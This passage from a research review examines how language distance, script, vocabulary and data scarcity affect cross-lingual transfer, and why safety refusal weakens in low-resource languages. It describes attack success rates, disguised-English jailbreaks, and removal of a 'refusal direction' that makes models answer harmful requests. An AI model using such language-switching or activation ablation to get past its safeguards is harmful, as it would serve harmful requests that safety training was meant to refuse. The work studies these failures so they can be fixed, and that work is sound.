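Several things could make distance look more important than it is. A language's share of Common Crawl only approximates its share of a model's training data, because developers filter and rebalance the text. If they used more text in European languages than web share suggests, part of the effect of that text would show up as an effect of distance. The analysis also doesn't control for script or language family. Of the 37 languages, 25 are Indo-European, and the rest include most of those with the least English-like word order, such as Japanese, Korean and Turkish. Finally, round-trip translation requires the model to convert English sentences into the target language, which is probably harder when the word order differs, whereas refusing a request in Korean requires no translation.

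The study included only languages that make up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, because estimates for languages with smaller shares may be unreliable. It therefore left out languages such as Zulu, Swahili and Icelandic, where distance could matter more or less.

### Transfer between pairs of languages

The largest public set of transfer measurements comes from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They studied pretraining, asking whether a model learns one language faster or more slowly when it learns another at the same time. First they trained a model on the target language alone, using 42 billion tokens. Then they trained another of the same size on equal parts of the source and target languages, and counted how many tokens it needed to predict target-language text equally well:

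transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model ÷ tokens for the monolingual model)

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, it has used 42 billion target-language tokens, the same as the monolingual model. The source language made no difference, so the score is 0. If the bilingual model needs only 63 billion tokens in total, the source language helped and the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the source language hindered learning and the score is −0.5.

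Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 matrix from other training results. Most languages interfered with each other. The average transfer score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. The researchers infer that shared fragments of text are a main route for transfer, more so than grammar or vocabulary as such.

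English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 targets, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). Hebrew was fourth, with 11, although it is unrelated to most of the other languages and has its own script. The benefit often went only one way. Across all pairs, the score from language A to language B had almost no correlation with the score from B to A (−0.11), though pairs that shared both family and script were more symmetrical. Distance can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

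### What a random forest learns from 387 features

Training hundreds of models is expensive, so Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, tried to predict the ATLAS scores from linguistic features in free grammar databases. They kept the 24 languages with good coverage in Grambank, which gave 552 ordered pairs, and described each language by 195 features from Grambank and 192 from WALS.

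Their main predictor was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the pairs by a series of questions, such as whether the source language has postpositions. To test a predictor, they hid all pairs that included one language, trained on the others and predicted the hidden scores, then repeated this for every language. The correlations between predicted and actual scores were:

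| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One typological similarity score | 0.037 |
| Similarity, script, family and geographic distance in a linear model | 0.162 |
| Random forest on five non-typological descriptors | 0.620 |
| Random forest on 387 typological features | 0.705 |

The top and bottom rows use the same databases, so the difference must come from how the predictors use them. A similarity score reduces each language pair to one number, which is the same in both directions. The forest receives the complete profiles of the source and target languages and a list of the features on which they differ, so it can learn facts about individual languages that are unrelated to similarity.

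In the ATLAS data, some languages are poor sources for nearly every target. The average score is −1.09 with Mandarin as the source and −1.22 with Pashto, compared with about 0 for English. With only 24 languages, a profile of 387 features identifies a language almost as well as its name does. When Greek is held out, the forest's training data still includes Mandarin as a source for 22 other languages, so the forest can predict, without comparing the two languages, that Mandarin will not help Greek.

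Other results in the paper support this reading. When Harmsen and colleagues hid both languages of each test pair from the forest, the correlation dropped to 0.405. When they gave each language another language's WALS profile, the forest averaged 0.751, which was better than with the correct profiles. It did better still with Grambank alone, at 0.78. The forest seems to have found patterns in the WALS data that held among the training languages but not for the hidden one.

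The forest is also sensitive to the missing data that affects all typological databases. Adding Telugu, Thai and Indonesian, whose profiles are somewhat less complete, raised the correlation for unseen languages from 0.405 to 0.514. Adding Central Kurdish, for which Grambank has only 8% of the values, reduced it to −0.012.

The five non-typological descriptors were script, family, branch within the family, geographic region and the size of the language's Wikipedia. They probably reach 0.620 for the same reason. Knowing that a language is written in Devanagari, belongs to a particular branch of Indo-European and has a Wikipedia of a certain size nearly identifies it too. The typological forest's lead of 0.085 is small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.41. When the researchers chose both forests' settings without using the hidden languages, the lead nearly vanished,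 with 0.580 for typology and 0.571 for the other descriptors.

Harmsen and colleagues conclude that script and family do not explain the typological signal, because the forest still did well when they held out an entire script (0.776) or an entire family (0.729). But most of those test pairs included one language that was in the training data, so the forest could use what it had learned about that language.

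In another analysis, they averaged transfer in the two directions for each language pair and compared the result with several measures of distance. Languages closer in typology transferred better, with a correlation of 0.27, and sharing a script had a slightly stronger correlation (0.33). When they analyzed typology, script, family and geography together, only script remained statistically significant. For pretraining, closeness is modestly associated with transfer, and most of that association may come from shared script.

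### Is English a good source because of its data?

English may top the ATLAS ranking mainly because it has so much good text, and less because of its structure. To try to separate these explanations, Harmsen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the transfer score from the Wikipedia article counts of both languages, whether their scripts differ, and their family and geographic distances. They then subtracted this prediction from the actual score and ranked the source languages by the remainder.

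English fell from first place to eleventh of 24, and Marathi and Filipino took the top two places with nearly equal averages. Because English has by far the largest Wikipedia, the linear model predicted that it would be an excellent source. English exceeded that prediction, but by less than Marathi exceeded its own much lower one. Marathi's lead over English was statistically clear when the researchers resampled the target languages, but less clear when they compared it with the leads produced by shuffling the transfer scores (*p* = 0.055). They do not regard any particular language as the true winner.

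The adjustment is also shaky. The linear model explained 12% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to and almost none for languages held out of the fitting. No other language has as much text as English, so the data can't show how a structurally different language with equal resources would do. This abundance of text plausibly accounts for part of English's advantage as a source language, but how much is unknown.

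Mandarin, Japanese and Korean stayed near the bottom after the adjustment, though all three have plenty of text. Abundant text was evidently not enough to make a language a helpful source for the others.

### The best measure changes with the task

Researchers who look for the most important kind of distance often contradict one another, and differences between tasks are one reason. In their study of 263 languages, Blaschke and colleagues used the same similarity measures for parsing, tagging and topic classification (deciding, for example, whether a sentence is about sports or politics). The strongest predictor depended on the task and on the form of the input:

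| Task and input | Best predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Syntactic similarity | 0.57 |
| Tagging | Syntactic similarity | 0.37 |
| Topics, from character sequences | Shared trigrams | 0.65 |
| Topics, from sequences in Latin letters | Lexical similarity | 0.61 |
| Topics, from mBERT representations | Shared characters | 0.27 |

The topic rows use the same sentences and labels, so they differ only in the input to the classifier. A classifier that counts character sequences can transfer only through strings that both languages use. Converting all the text to Latin letters reduced the correlation between shared characters and transfer from 0.49 to 0.11 and made related words the best predictor.

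With mBERT representations, no similarity measure predicted much. Accuracy depended mainly on whether mBERT's pretraining data included the languages. It averaged 68% with both included, 47% with only the target, 36% with only the source and 33% with neither. Of the five setups, this is the most like refusal in a modern chatbot, because a pretrained multilingual model has to classify whole sentences by meaning, and it is also the one where distance mattered least. However, mBERT is a small model from 2018, and the classifier used it without fine-tuning it.

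The correlation between syntactic similarity and parsing performance also depended on pretraining. It rose from 0.57 to 0.69 when Blaschke and colleagues counted only target languages that mBERT had seen. A model may need some knowledge of a language before structural closeness can help. If so, distance would have its clearest effect among languages with a fair amount of text and matter less among those the model barely knows.

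Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*, held the amount of task data constant by training taggers on 2,000 sentences in each of 18 source languages. They then built programs to predict the best source languages for each target language, and scored the predictions much as in the LangRank study, but on a scale from 0 to 1. For XLM-R, programs that used only distances scored 0.64 with URIEL's syntactic data and 0.57 with Grambank's. Replacing the distances with full lists of shared features raised the scores to 0.67 and 0.71, respectively. Adding facts about the texts, such as how many words they shared, raised them to 0.78 and 0.83.

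As with the ATLAS forest, detailed profiles worked better than distances. The reason may be similar, since every source language in the test had also appeared in training, so the program could learn which ones were good sources in general. Family distance was still the most useful single feature for both XLM-R and mBERT. Word overlap was more useful for an older kind of network with no multilingual pretraining. Rice and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already give a model much of what shared words would otherwise provide. Thirteen of their 20 target languages were Indo-European, so family distance mostly separated Indo-European languages from the rest.

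Syntactic distance is a reasonable first choice for predicting refusal, given its results on knowledge and reading comprehension in current models, but the analysis should also include script and lexical similarity. Working well for parsing is not a good reason to choose a distance measure for refusal.

### Recognizing abuse and refusing a request

Abusive-language detection, which classifies messages as abusive or not, is probably the ordinary task closest to safety. Companies need classifiers in many languages but have labeled examples in only a few, so they often train a classifier in one language and use it in another. In 2022, Juuso Eronen and colleagues studied which source language to use for this task and found that transfer tended to work better between more similar languages.

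That finding makes it more plausible that distance affects how well a model recognizes harm. But a harmful request need not contain abusive language. "Could you please explain how to start a car without its key?" is polite, and a classifier trained on insults would be unlikely to flag it. Conversely, a moderator who asks what a slur means should get an answer, even though the question contains an abusive word. Abuse often depends on particular words, so shared vocabulary could help a model detect abuse much more than it helps the model refuse harmful requests.

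To refuse a harmful request, a chatbot has to recognize it and then decline it, while a detector only has to label it. A chatbot might represent a request in Thai as harmful and still answer it, because its safety training linked harmfulness to refusal mainly in English. Distance from English could affect recognition, the link to refusal, or both, and a detection test measures only recognition.

The two tasks also differ when a model barely understands a language. An abuse detector becomes less accurate. A chatbot may be unable to write a useful answer, as GPT-4 often was in Hmong, which keeps its attack success rate (ASR) down even if it seldom refuses. If distance from English reduces understanding, accuracy in detecting abuse should fall steadily as distance grows. The ASR could rise at first, as refusal weakens, and then fall in the most distant languages, where the model can no longer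 give harmful help. A single correlation between distance and ASR could miss this rise and fall.

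## Experiments that change word order or vocabulary alone

Correlations across natural languages can't show which difference from English weakens transfer, because the differences occur together. Japanese, for example, differs in word order, script, vocabulary and word formation. To separate their effects, researchers change one property of a text and leave the rest as it was. They have used this method to study grammar, inference and translation, but apparently not refusal.

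### The gap between SVO and SOV languages

An early and influential result on word order comes from Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* They fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech in one language and tested it in another, using 41 languages. The average accuracies were:

| Language of training | Tested on other SVO languages | Tested on other SOV languages |
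|---|---|---|
| SVO | 81.6% | 66.5% |
| SOV | 64.0% | 64.2% |

Models trained on an SVO language did 15 points worse on SOV languages than on other SVO languages. If matching word order were the cause, models trained on an SOV language should have had a clear advantage on other SOV languages, but they did only 0.2 points better on those than on SVO languages. Most of the SVO languages in the study are European and many are related, while the SOV group includes Basque, Tamil, Turkish and Japanese. The high score for transfer between SVO languages may therefore come as much from common ancestry and shared words as from word order.

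The amount of pretraining data is another possible cause. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports a similar gap in how accurately mBERT represents grammatical relations, and suggests that SOV languages did worse because mBERT was pretrained on less text in them.

### How a controlled experiment works

Most of the controlled experiments follow these steps:

1. Take a large collection of English text and apply one rule to every sentence. A word-order rule might turn "Sara ate apples" into "Sara apples ate". A vocabulary rule might replace each word with a symbol found in no other language and keep the order.
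2. Pretrain a small model on the altered text together with a second language, which can be ordinary English or a natural language such as Spanish.
3. Fine-tune the model on a task in one of the two languages.
4. Test it in the other, and compare its score with that of a model whose training text had no alteration.

The altered text has the same content and length as the original, so data volume can't explain a difference in scores. The usual test is XNLI, a set of inference questions in 15 languages. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33% accuracy.

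### Scrambled and reversed sentences

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created "Fake-English" by shifting the computer code of every character. The result had the grammar and content of English but shared no characters with any other language. They pretrained models on Fake-English and one natural language, fine-tuned them on inference in Fake-English and tested them in the natural language. In a further experiment, they randomly swapped word fragments within the pretraining sentences of both languages. The XNLI accuracies were:

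| Target language | Ordinary English | Fake-English | Fake-English, heavily scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Removing all shared vocabulary lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while scrambling word order lowered them by 8 to 17. K and colleagues concluded that shared vocabulary hardly matters and that similar structure is crucial. However, they scrambled only the pretraining text, so the models had to do the task on sentences in normal order, which they had never seen. Part of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with differences between languages.

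Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, got an even stronger result by reversing every sentence in their version of Fake-English. Reversal reduced the model's score for matching English words and sentences with their Fake-English equivalents from 0.70 to 0.01. The model was tiny, and its training text was a simplified New Testament of 228,000 words.

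A reversed language is not especially hard to learn on its own. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, trained models on altered versions of ten European languages and found that reversing sentences made them only slightly harder for the models to predict. Dufter and Schütze's model therefore probably learned both languages but failed to connect them.

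### Realistic changes of word order

No natural language has the word order of reversed or scrambled English. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023), a review of studies on transfer, argues that such extreme changes may exaggerate the importance of word order. It cites two studies that used both extreme and realistic changes.

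One of them, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, started from English, French, Arabic and Hindi. For each language, they pretrained models on the original text and an altered copy, fine-tuned on the original and tested on the copy. The table shows how many points the models lost compared with models fine-tuned directly on the altered copy:

| Task | Reversed | Scrambled | Realistic reordering | New script only |
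|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 10.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 30.2 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Finding names | 49.1 | 26.3 | 14.6 | 1.9 |

Realistic reordering lowered scores much less than reversal did, and the drop depended on the task. Scores on inference, which requires understanding whole sentences, fell by less than a point. But the realistic changes were modest for some languages. For example, English was rearranged into the word order of French, which is already similar.

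In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) tried a larger change, giving English text the word order of Japanese. They fine-tuned and tested RoBERTa, a model pretrained on ordinary English, on the altered text. Its accuracy on inference fell only from 88% to 86%, the same as with French word order. When they instead scrambled or erased what the model had learned about each word, accuracy fell to between 34% and 53%. Further pretraining on 15 million tokens of altered text raised it only to about 72%. Because RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the altered text, the experiment measures how easily a model adapts to a new language, whereas safety training has to transfer without fine-tuning in that language.

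### Phrases matter more than their order

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, Chai, Liang and Duan (2022) altered English and tested transfer to natural languages, which is closer to the usual situation. When they put English objects before verbs, as in Turkish, accuracy on XNLI rose from 72.5% to 73.3% in Turkish. But it also rose from 78.1% to 78.8% in Spanish, even though the change made English word order less like Spanish. Across the three changes and six target languages they tested, nearly every difference was below one point.

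Those changes were small, since moving the object reversed the order of only 3% of word pairs. Chai and colleagues therefore tried two more drastic alterations. In one, they shuffled the parts of each phrase but kept the phrase together, so that "a small village in India" could become "in India village a small". In the other, they shuffled all the words of a sentence freely. Both reversed about half of the word pairs, but the effects on XNLI were very different:

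| English text | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 73.9% | 69.5% |
| Shuffled within phrases | 76.4% | 71.3% | 70.2% |
| Shuffled freely | 39.8% | 35.1% | 39.2% |

Transfer still worked with almost any word order as long as the words in each phrase stayed together. This explains much of the conflict between the studies, because random scrambling breaks up phrases as well as changing word order, while natural languages with different word orders still have phrases.

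Word order had a clearer effect when Chai and colleagues used the pretrained models, without fine-tuning, to pick out a sentence's translation from up to 1,000 candidates. Putting English objects before verbs raised accuracy by about 6 points in Hindi and Turkish, which have that order, and lowered it by 4 to 7 points in the four languages that don't. A matching order seems to bring a model's representations of two languages closer together. After fine-tuning on natural language inference, word order had little effect.

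### Conflicting results on vocabulary

K and colleagues found almost no benefit from shared vocabulary, but Deshpande and colleagues found that the benefit depends on word order. In their experiments on English, changing only the script lowered inference scores by 2 points and reversing only the word order lowered them by 3, but doing both lowered them by 19. The pattern was weaker with realistic reordering, where the new script lowered scores by a further 3 points. Philippy and colleagues use this to explain K and colleagues' result. Spanish and Russian have a word order similar to that of English, so the models did not need shared words. Hindi has a different order, but it shared few word fragments with English in the first place.

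That explanation doesn't fit a newer experiment. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language, and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. With no shared tokens, accuracy on XNLI collapsed even in languages close to English:

| Target language | All natural overlap | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | No shared tokens |
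|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

The results may conflict because the two studies used different types of model. K and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words, whereas Kallini and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next token, as developers do with chatbots. The training data also differed, so the cause is uncertain. The newer result is probably the better guide to chatbots, although no real pair of languages is as separate as those in the last column, since even Arabic and Chinese web pages contain numbers, names and English words.

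Shared tokens with similar meanings were especially useful in Chinese and Arabic, where many were English words mixed into the text. If refusal works similarly, a model might more easily recognize an Arabic request as harmful when it contains an English term, such as the name of a drug.

### Translation with invented grammars

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages with made-up words. They gave GPT-5 the complete grammar and dictionary in the prompt and asked it to translate sentences from one language into the other. The source language was always SVO, and accuracy was almost the same whether the target was SVO, SOV or the very rare object–verb–subject.

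Word formation mattered more. GPT-5 did best when verbs did not change with their subject in either language, and worst when they changed only in the target language, even though Petty and colleagues accepted any of the verb's possible endings. Script also affected accuracy, which was highest for the Latin alphabet, lower for Cyrillic, lower still for Hebrew, and zero for Hebrew with vowel marks.

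These results show how well a strong model applies explicit rules, which is different from transferring what it learned in training. The task also required GPT-5 to write in the new language, whereas a model only has to understand a harmful request to refuse it, so difficulty with Hebrew vowel marks may have little bearing on refusal. The effect of word endings is still a reason for caution about the earlier experiments, which rearranged or relabeled words but seldom changed how words are formed.

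### Interventions inside the model

Researchers can also study transfer by altering a model's activations instead of the languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

In one test, a model reads "The man near the cabinet", which should continue with "is". The researchers look for a direction *a* in its activations that controls this choice. They take the activation *b* from that sentence and the activation *s* from "The men near the cabinet", and replace the part of *b* that lies along *a* with the corresponding part of *s*:

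new activation = b + (s · a − b · a) × a

If *a* carries the information about number, the model should now predict "are". The researchers then apply the direction they found in English to an Italian sentence. If the prediction changes from *è* to *sono*, the model uses at least part of the same mechanism in both languages.

The directions transferred between languages for verb agreement and two other constructions, and they transferred better between languages with similar syntax. Syntactic distance was a statistically significant predictor of transfer at all nine sentence positions that Boguraev and colleagues analyzed. Language family explained the pattern less well.

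This is compatible with the finding that word order hardly affects inference, because verb agreement is a matter of grammar, and grammatical tasks were also more sensitive to word order in the earlier experiments. Moreover, Boguraev and colleagues manipulated activations, not distance. Languages with similar syntax also shared more tokens and more related words, and there were too few languages to separate these effects.

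The researchers checked data volume in one model, mGPT. Languages that transferred well in both directions tended to be typologically close to the others, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 for the three constructions. The correlations between transfer and the amount of training text were 0.20 to 0.72. Each comparison included only 7 to 13 languages, so this is weak evidence that distance matters more than data.

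Researchers could apply the method to refusal, which also depends partly on a single direction in a model's activations. But a direction that controls the choice between "is" and "are" may not transfer in the same way as one that controls whether a model answers a question about explosives.

### What a test of refusal would look like

No published study seems to have changed only the word order or vocabulary of a language and measured how well refusal transfers to it. Some jailbreaks reverse or encode a request, but they test whether a model refuses harmful requests in disguised English, not in another language it learned in pretraining.

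Refusal, like inference, depends on meaning. If the two transfer in the same way, a different word order should weaken refusal only slightly, but unfamiliar vocabulary could weaken it a lot.

Inference may be too easy a test of word order, though. Chai and colleagues' models still scored about 70% in English when the words were in random order, so individual words give away many of the answers. The same is true of many harmful requests. A model can refuse "how to build a bomb" because of the word "bomb" alone. Word order matters more in a pair like these:

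- "How do I get into my neighbor's email account?"
- "How do I stop my neighbor getting into my email account?"

The two requests use nearly the same words, but only the first is harmful. A good experiment would use many such pairs so that a model could not succeed by reacting to single words.

The researchers would pretrain a model on equal amounts of text in ordinary English and three altered versions: one with Japanese word order, one with a new vocabulary and one with both. They would then train the model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary English only, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO), and test it in all four versions. A program could convert the requests by rule, which would preserve their meaning and avoid translators' errors.

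If the changes have separate effects, the increase in attack success rate (ASR) with both should be roughly the sum of the increases with each. The difference from that sum is their interaction:

interaction = ASR(both) − ASR(order) − ASR(vocabulary) + ASR(English)

Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) were 2% in ordinary English, 4% with the new word order, 10% with the new vocabulary and 30% with both. The two changes would add 2 and 8 points separately but 28 together, so the interaction would be 18 points. Most of the harm would then come from the combination, as it did in Deshpande and colleagues' test with reversed sentences.

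The researchers would also need to measure how well the model understands each version, using its accuracy on inference and its answers to the harmless requests. If it understood all four equally well but refused fewer harmful requests in one of them, the safety training itself would have failed to transfer. If understanding fell too, the altered language might be harder for the model to learn. Safety training a second copy of the model in the altered language would show how often it could learn to refuse there.

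## How a model comes to refuse a request in another language

To refuse a harmful request in Thai, a model has to split the text into tokens, represent what the request means, register that it is harmful and produce a refusal. Distance from English and a shortage of text could each interfere at any step:

| Step | Possible effect of distance | Possible effect of scarce data |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The request has few tokens in common with English | The tokenizer breaks words into small fragments |
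| Shared representation | Different grammar and vocabulary make the request's activations less like those of its English equivalent | The model has seen the words too rarely to learn their meaning |
| Signal of harm | The signal points in a different direction from the English one | The signal is weak or noisy |
| Threshold | The signal is lower than in English and misses a threshold set by English training | The model has seen no safety examples that would correct the threshold |
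| Refusal | The parts of the model that produce English refusals respond less to the language | The model has seen few refusals in the language |

A harmful answer looks much the same whichever step failed, so researchers study the model's activations as well as its answers.

### Tokens and comprehension

Developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a large sample of text. Frequent sequences of characters become single tokens, so most common English words stay whole. Amharic uses a non-Latin script and has little text online, so a tokenizer may break one Amharic word into many fragments. Russian also uses a non-Latin script, but its common words usually need few tokens because the web has so much Russian text.

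In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and had native speakers read the answers. In Amharic, the models often restated the request or produced corrupted characters. In Swahili, one model, Mistral, evidently understood a request and gave a fluent, harmful answer.

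Poor comprehension can reduce harmful answers without any increase in refusals, as GPT-4's answers in Hmong showed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern in four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could identify the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful answers was lower in those languages, at 52.7%, than in English, at 64.3%. Refusals made up 70% of the non-harmful answers in English but only 23% to 61% in the six other languages tested, where failed answers, such as confused or unusable text, were more common.

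### A representation shared between languages

In the middle layers of a multilingual model, a request and its translation produce similar activations. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major languages of India. They trained a classifier to identify from the model's activations which of six languages a text was in. It was right 99.6% of the time in an early layer, 40% in layer 11 and 96% in the last layer. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The activations seem to lose much of what distinguishes the languages by the middle layers and regain it before the model writes an answer.

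Distance could limit this overlap even when two languages have equal amounts of text. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with small models that each learned a single language. The models had the same design and matched amounts of text. For each pair of languages, the researchers gave both models the same sentences in translation and compared the activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

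CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y each have one row of activations per sentence, with the average subtracted. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the sentences in the same way relative to one another, even if one arrangement is a rotation of the other.

None of the models had been trained on another's language, yet their average CKA was between 0.7 and 0.8 for whole sentences, compared with less than 0.2 when the researchers paired sentences at random. English aligned best with close relatives, scoring 0.82 with German and 0.81 with French, compared with 0.64 with Chinese and Arabic. Over all 36 pairs of nine languages, alignment correlated at −0.60 with URIEL's syntactic distance and at −0.45 with distance by language family.

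Zhou and colleagues also measured how poorly each pair of models predicted text in their own languages. That measure alone explained 19% of the variation in alignment, syntactic distance alone explained 36%, and the two together explained about 38%. Differences in model quality therefore do not seem to account for the effect of distance.

This is good evidence that distance affects the shared representation, but it doesn't show that distance causes refusal to fail. Alignment rose steadily as the researchers increased the training text from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. With 1,000 megabytes, the Swahili model had a CKA of 0.82 with the English model in the middle layer, and the Amharic model had 0.81, though the Amharic result is less impressive because random pairs of sentences scored 0.41. Chatbots often fail to refuse in both languages, but these results suggest that the languages' structure would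 not prevent a good match with English if there were more text.

### Reading a signal and using it

A 17-language study of grammar suggests that the distance between languages may affect how well a signal can be read across them more than how well the signal works. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), Rahbar trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect verb-agreement errors from a multilingual model's activations in one language, then tested it in the others. Accuracy fell as syntactic distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered language pairs.

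Much of this correlation may be due to poor probes. The probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even in their own language, and all four languages are far from most of the others. Without these languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47. But removing them also narrowed the range of distances, which can itself weaken a correlation, so the true effect of distance is uncertain.

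Rahbar then added the direction found in one language to the model's activations while it processed text in another. In 223 of the 272 language pairs, this strengthened the model's preference for the correct sentence more than random directions of the same size did. The benefit declined only slightly with distance (−0.22), and the decline was not significant when Rahbar treated the languages as the units (*p* = 0.155). Treating the 272 pairs as independent observations would make it highly significant (*p* = 0.0006), but the pairs come from only 17 languages.

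The same caution applies to Zhou and colleagues' 36 pairs, because each of their nine languages appears in eight pairs. Rahbar's result also doesn't rule out an effect on steering, and Boguraev and colleagues found that syntactic distance predicted how well their interventions on verb agreement transferred. None of these experiments tested refusal.

### The refusal direction

If *h* is a model's activation at a chosen layer and token, the refusal direction *r* is:

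r = average h(harmful requests) − average h(harmless requests)

Dividing *r* by its length gives a direction *v* of length 1. The score of a request *x* is how far its activation extends in that direction:

score(x) = h(x) · v

Researchers can also change the activation. They remove the direction by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it, or strengthen the signal by adding a multiple of *r*:

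removal: h′ = h − (h · v) × v

addition: h′ = h + α × r

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

That work was in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended it to 14 languages, using machine translations, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. When they removed the English direction, models answered far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked almost as well, generally raising the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more. The directions were nearly parallel across languages.

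Thai differs from English in family and script, so these kinds of distance do not stop two languages from sharing a refusal direction. However, the method favors finding agreement between languages. Before computing a language's direction, Wang and colleagues left out harmful requests for which the model was unlikely to begin its response with a refusal, so the directions describe requests that the model was already inclined to refuse.

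The researchers explain failures outside English by poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for a single request is:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here *a* is the request's average distance from others of its own kind, and *b* is its average distance from requests of the other kind. The average over all requests is near 1 when the two groups are compact and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap.

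| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Separation is lower in all the other languages than in English, but it does not decline steadily with distance, since German is hardly better than Chinese or Thai. The scores also predict refusal poorly. Llama separates the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German, although it answers most harmful requests in Yoruba and very few in German.

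*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports a closer link in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a different measure. It measures how far harmful requests lie from the region that harmless ones occupy in the model's representation space. The more this distance shrank relative to English, the higher the attack success rate (ASR) was.

### A signal below the threshold

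In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) challenge the idea that models fail to recognize harm. They extended Wang and colleagues' dataset to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they usually answered either kind.

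The researchers computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored requests in all 23 languages by their position along it. They call it a harmfulness direction, but the formula is the same as for the refusal direction. They measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance in all 23, including those in which the models seldom refused.

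This is compatible with the low silhouette scores. A silhouette score depends on every dimension of the activations, so differences in topic or wording can lower it even when two groups are easy to separate along the single direction used for this AUC.

Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 6. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 2, so the model refuses most of the harmful ones. In Khmer, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones −3. The gap is still 8, but most harmful requests now score below 6. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, refusals in low-resource languages increased, but the researchers had to add more of it than in high-resource languages.

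They then built a correction. A small classifier judges whether a request is harmful, and the program adds the direction if so and removes it if not. The table shows its effect on the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over six low-resource languages:

| Model | No correction | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 64 examples in the target language |
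|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

A few dozen examples could not teach a model a new language, so the improvement supports the view that much of the necessary information was already in the model. Gemma's classifier was almost as accurate with examples from another low-resource language (0.908) as with examples from the target language (0.912), though few of the six languages are related. Llama's classifier was much less accurate with examples from another language (0.628) than with examples from the target language (0.804).

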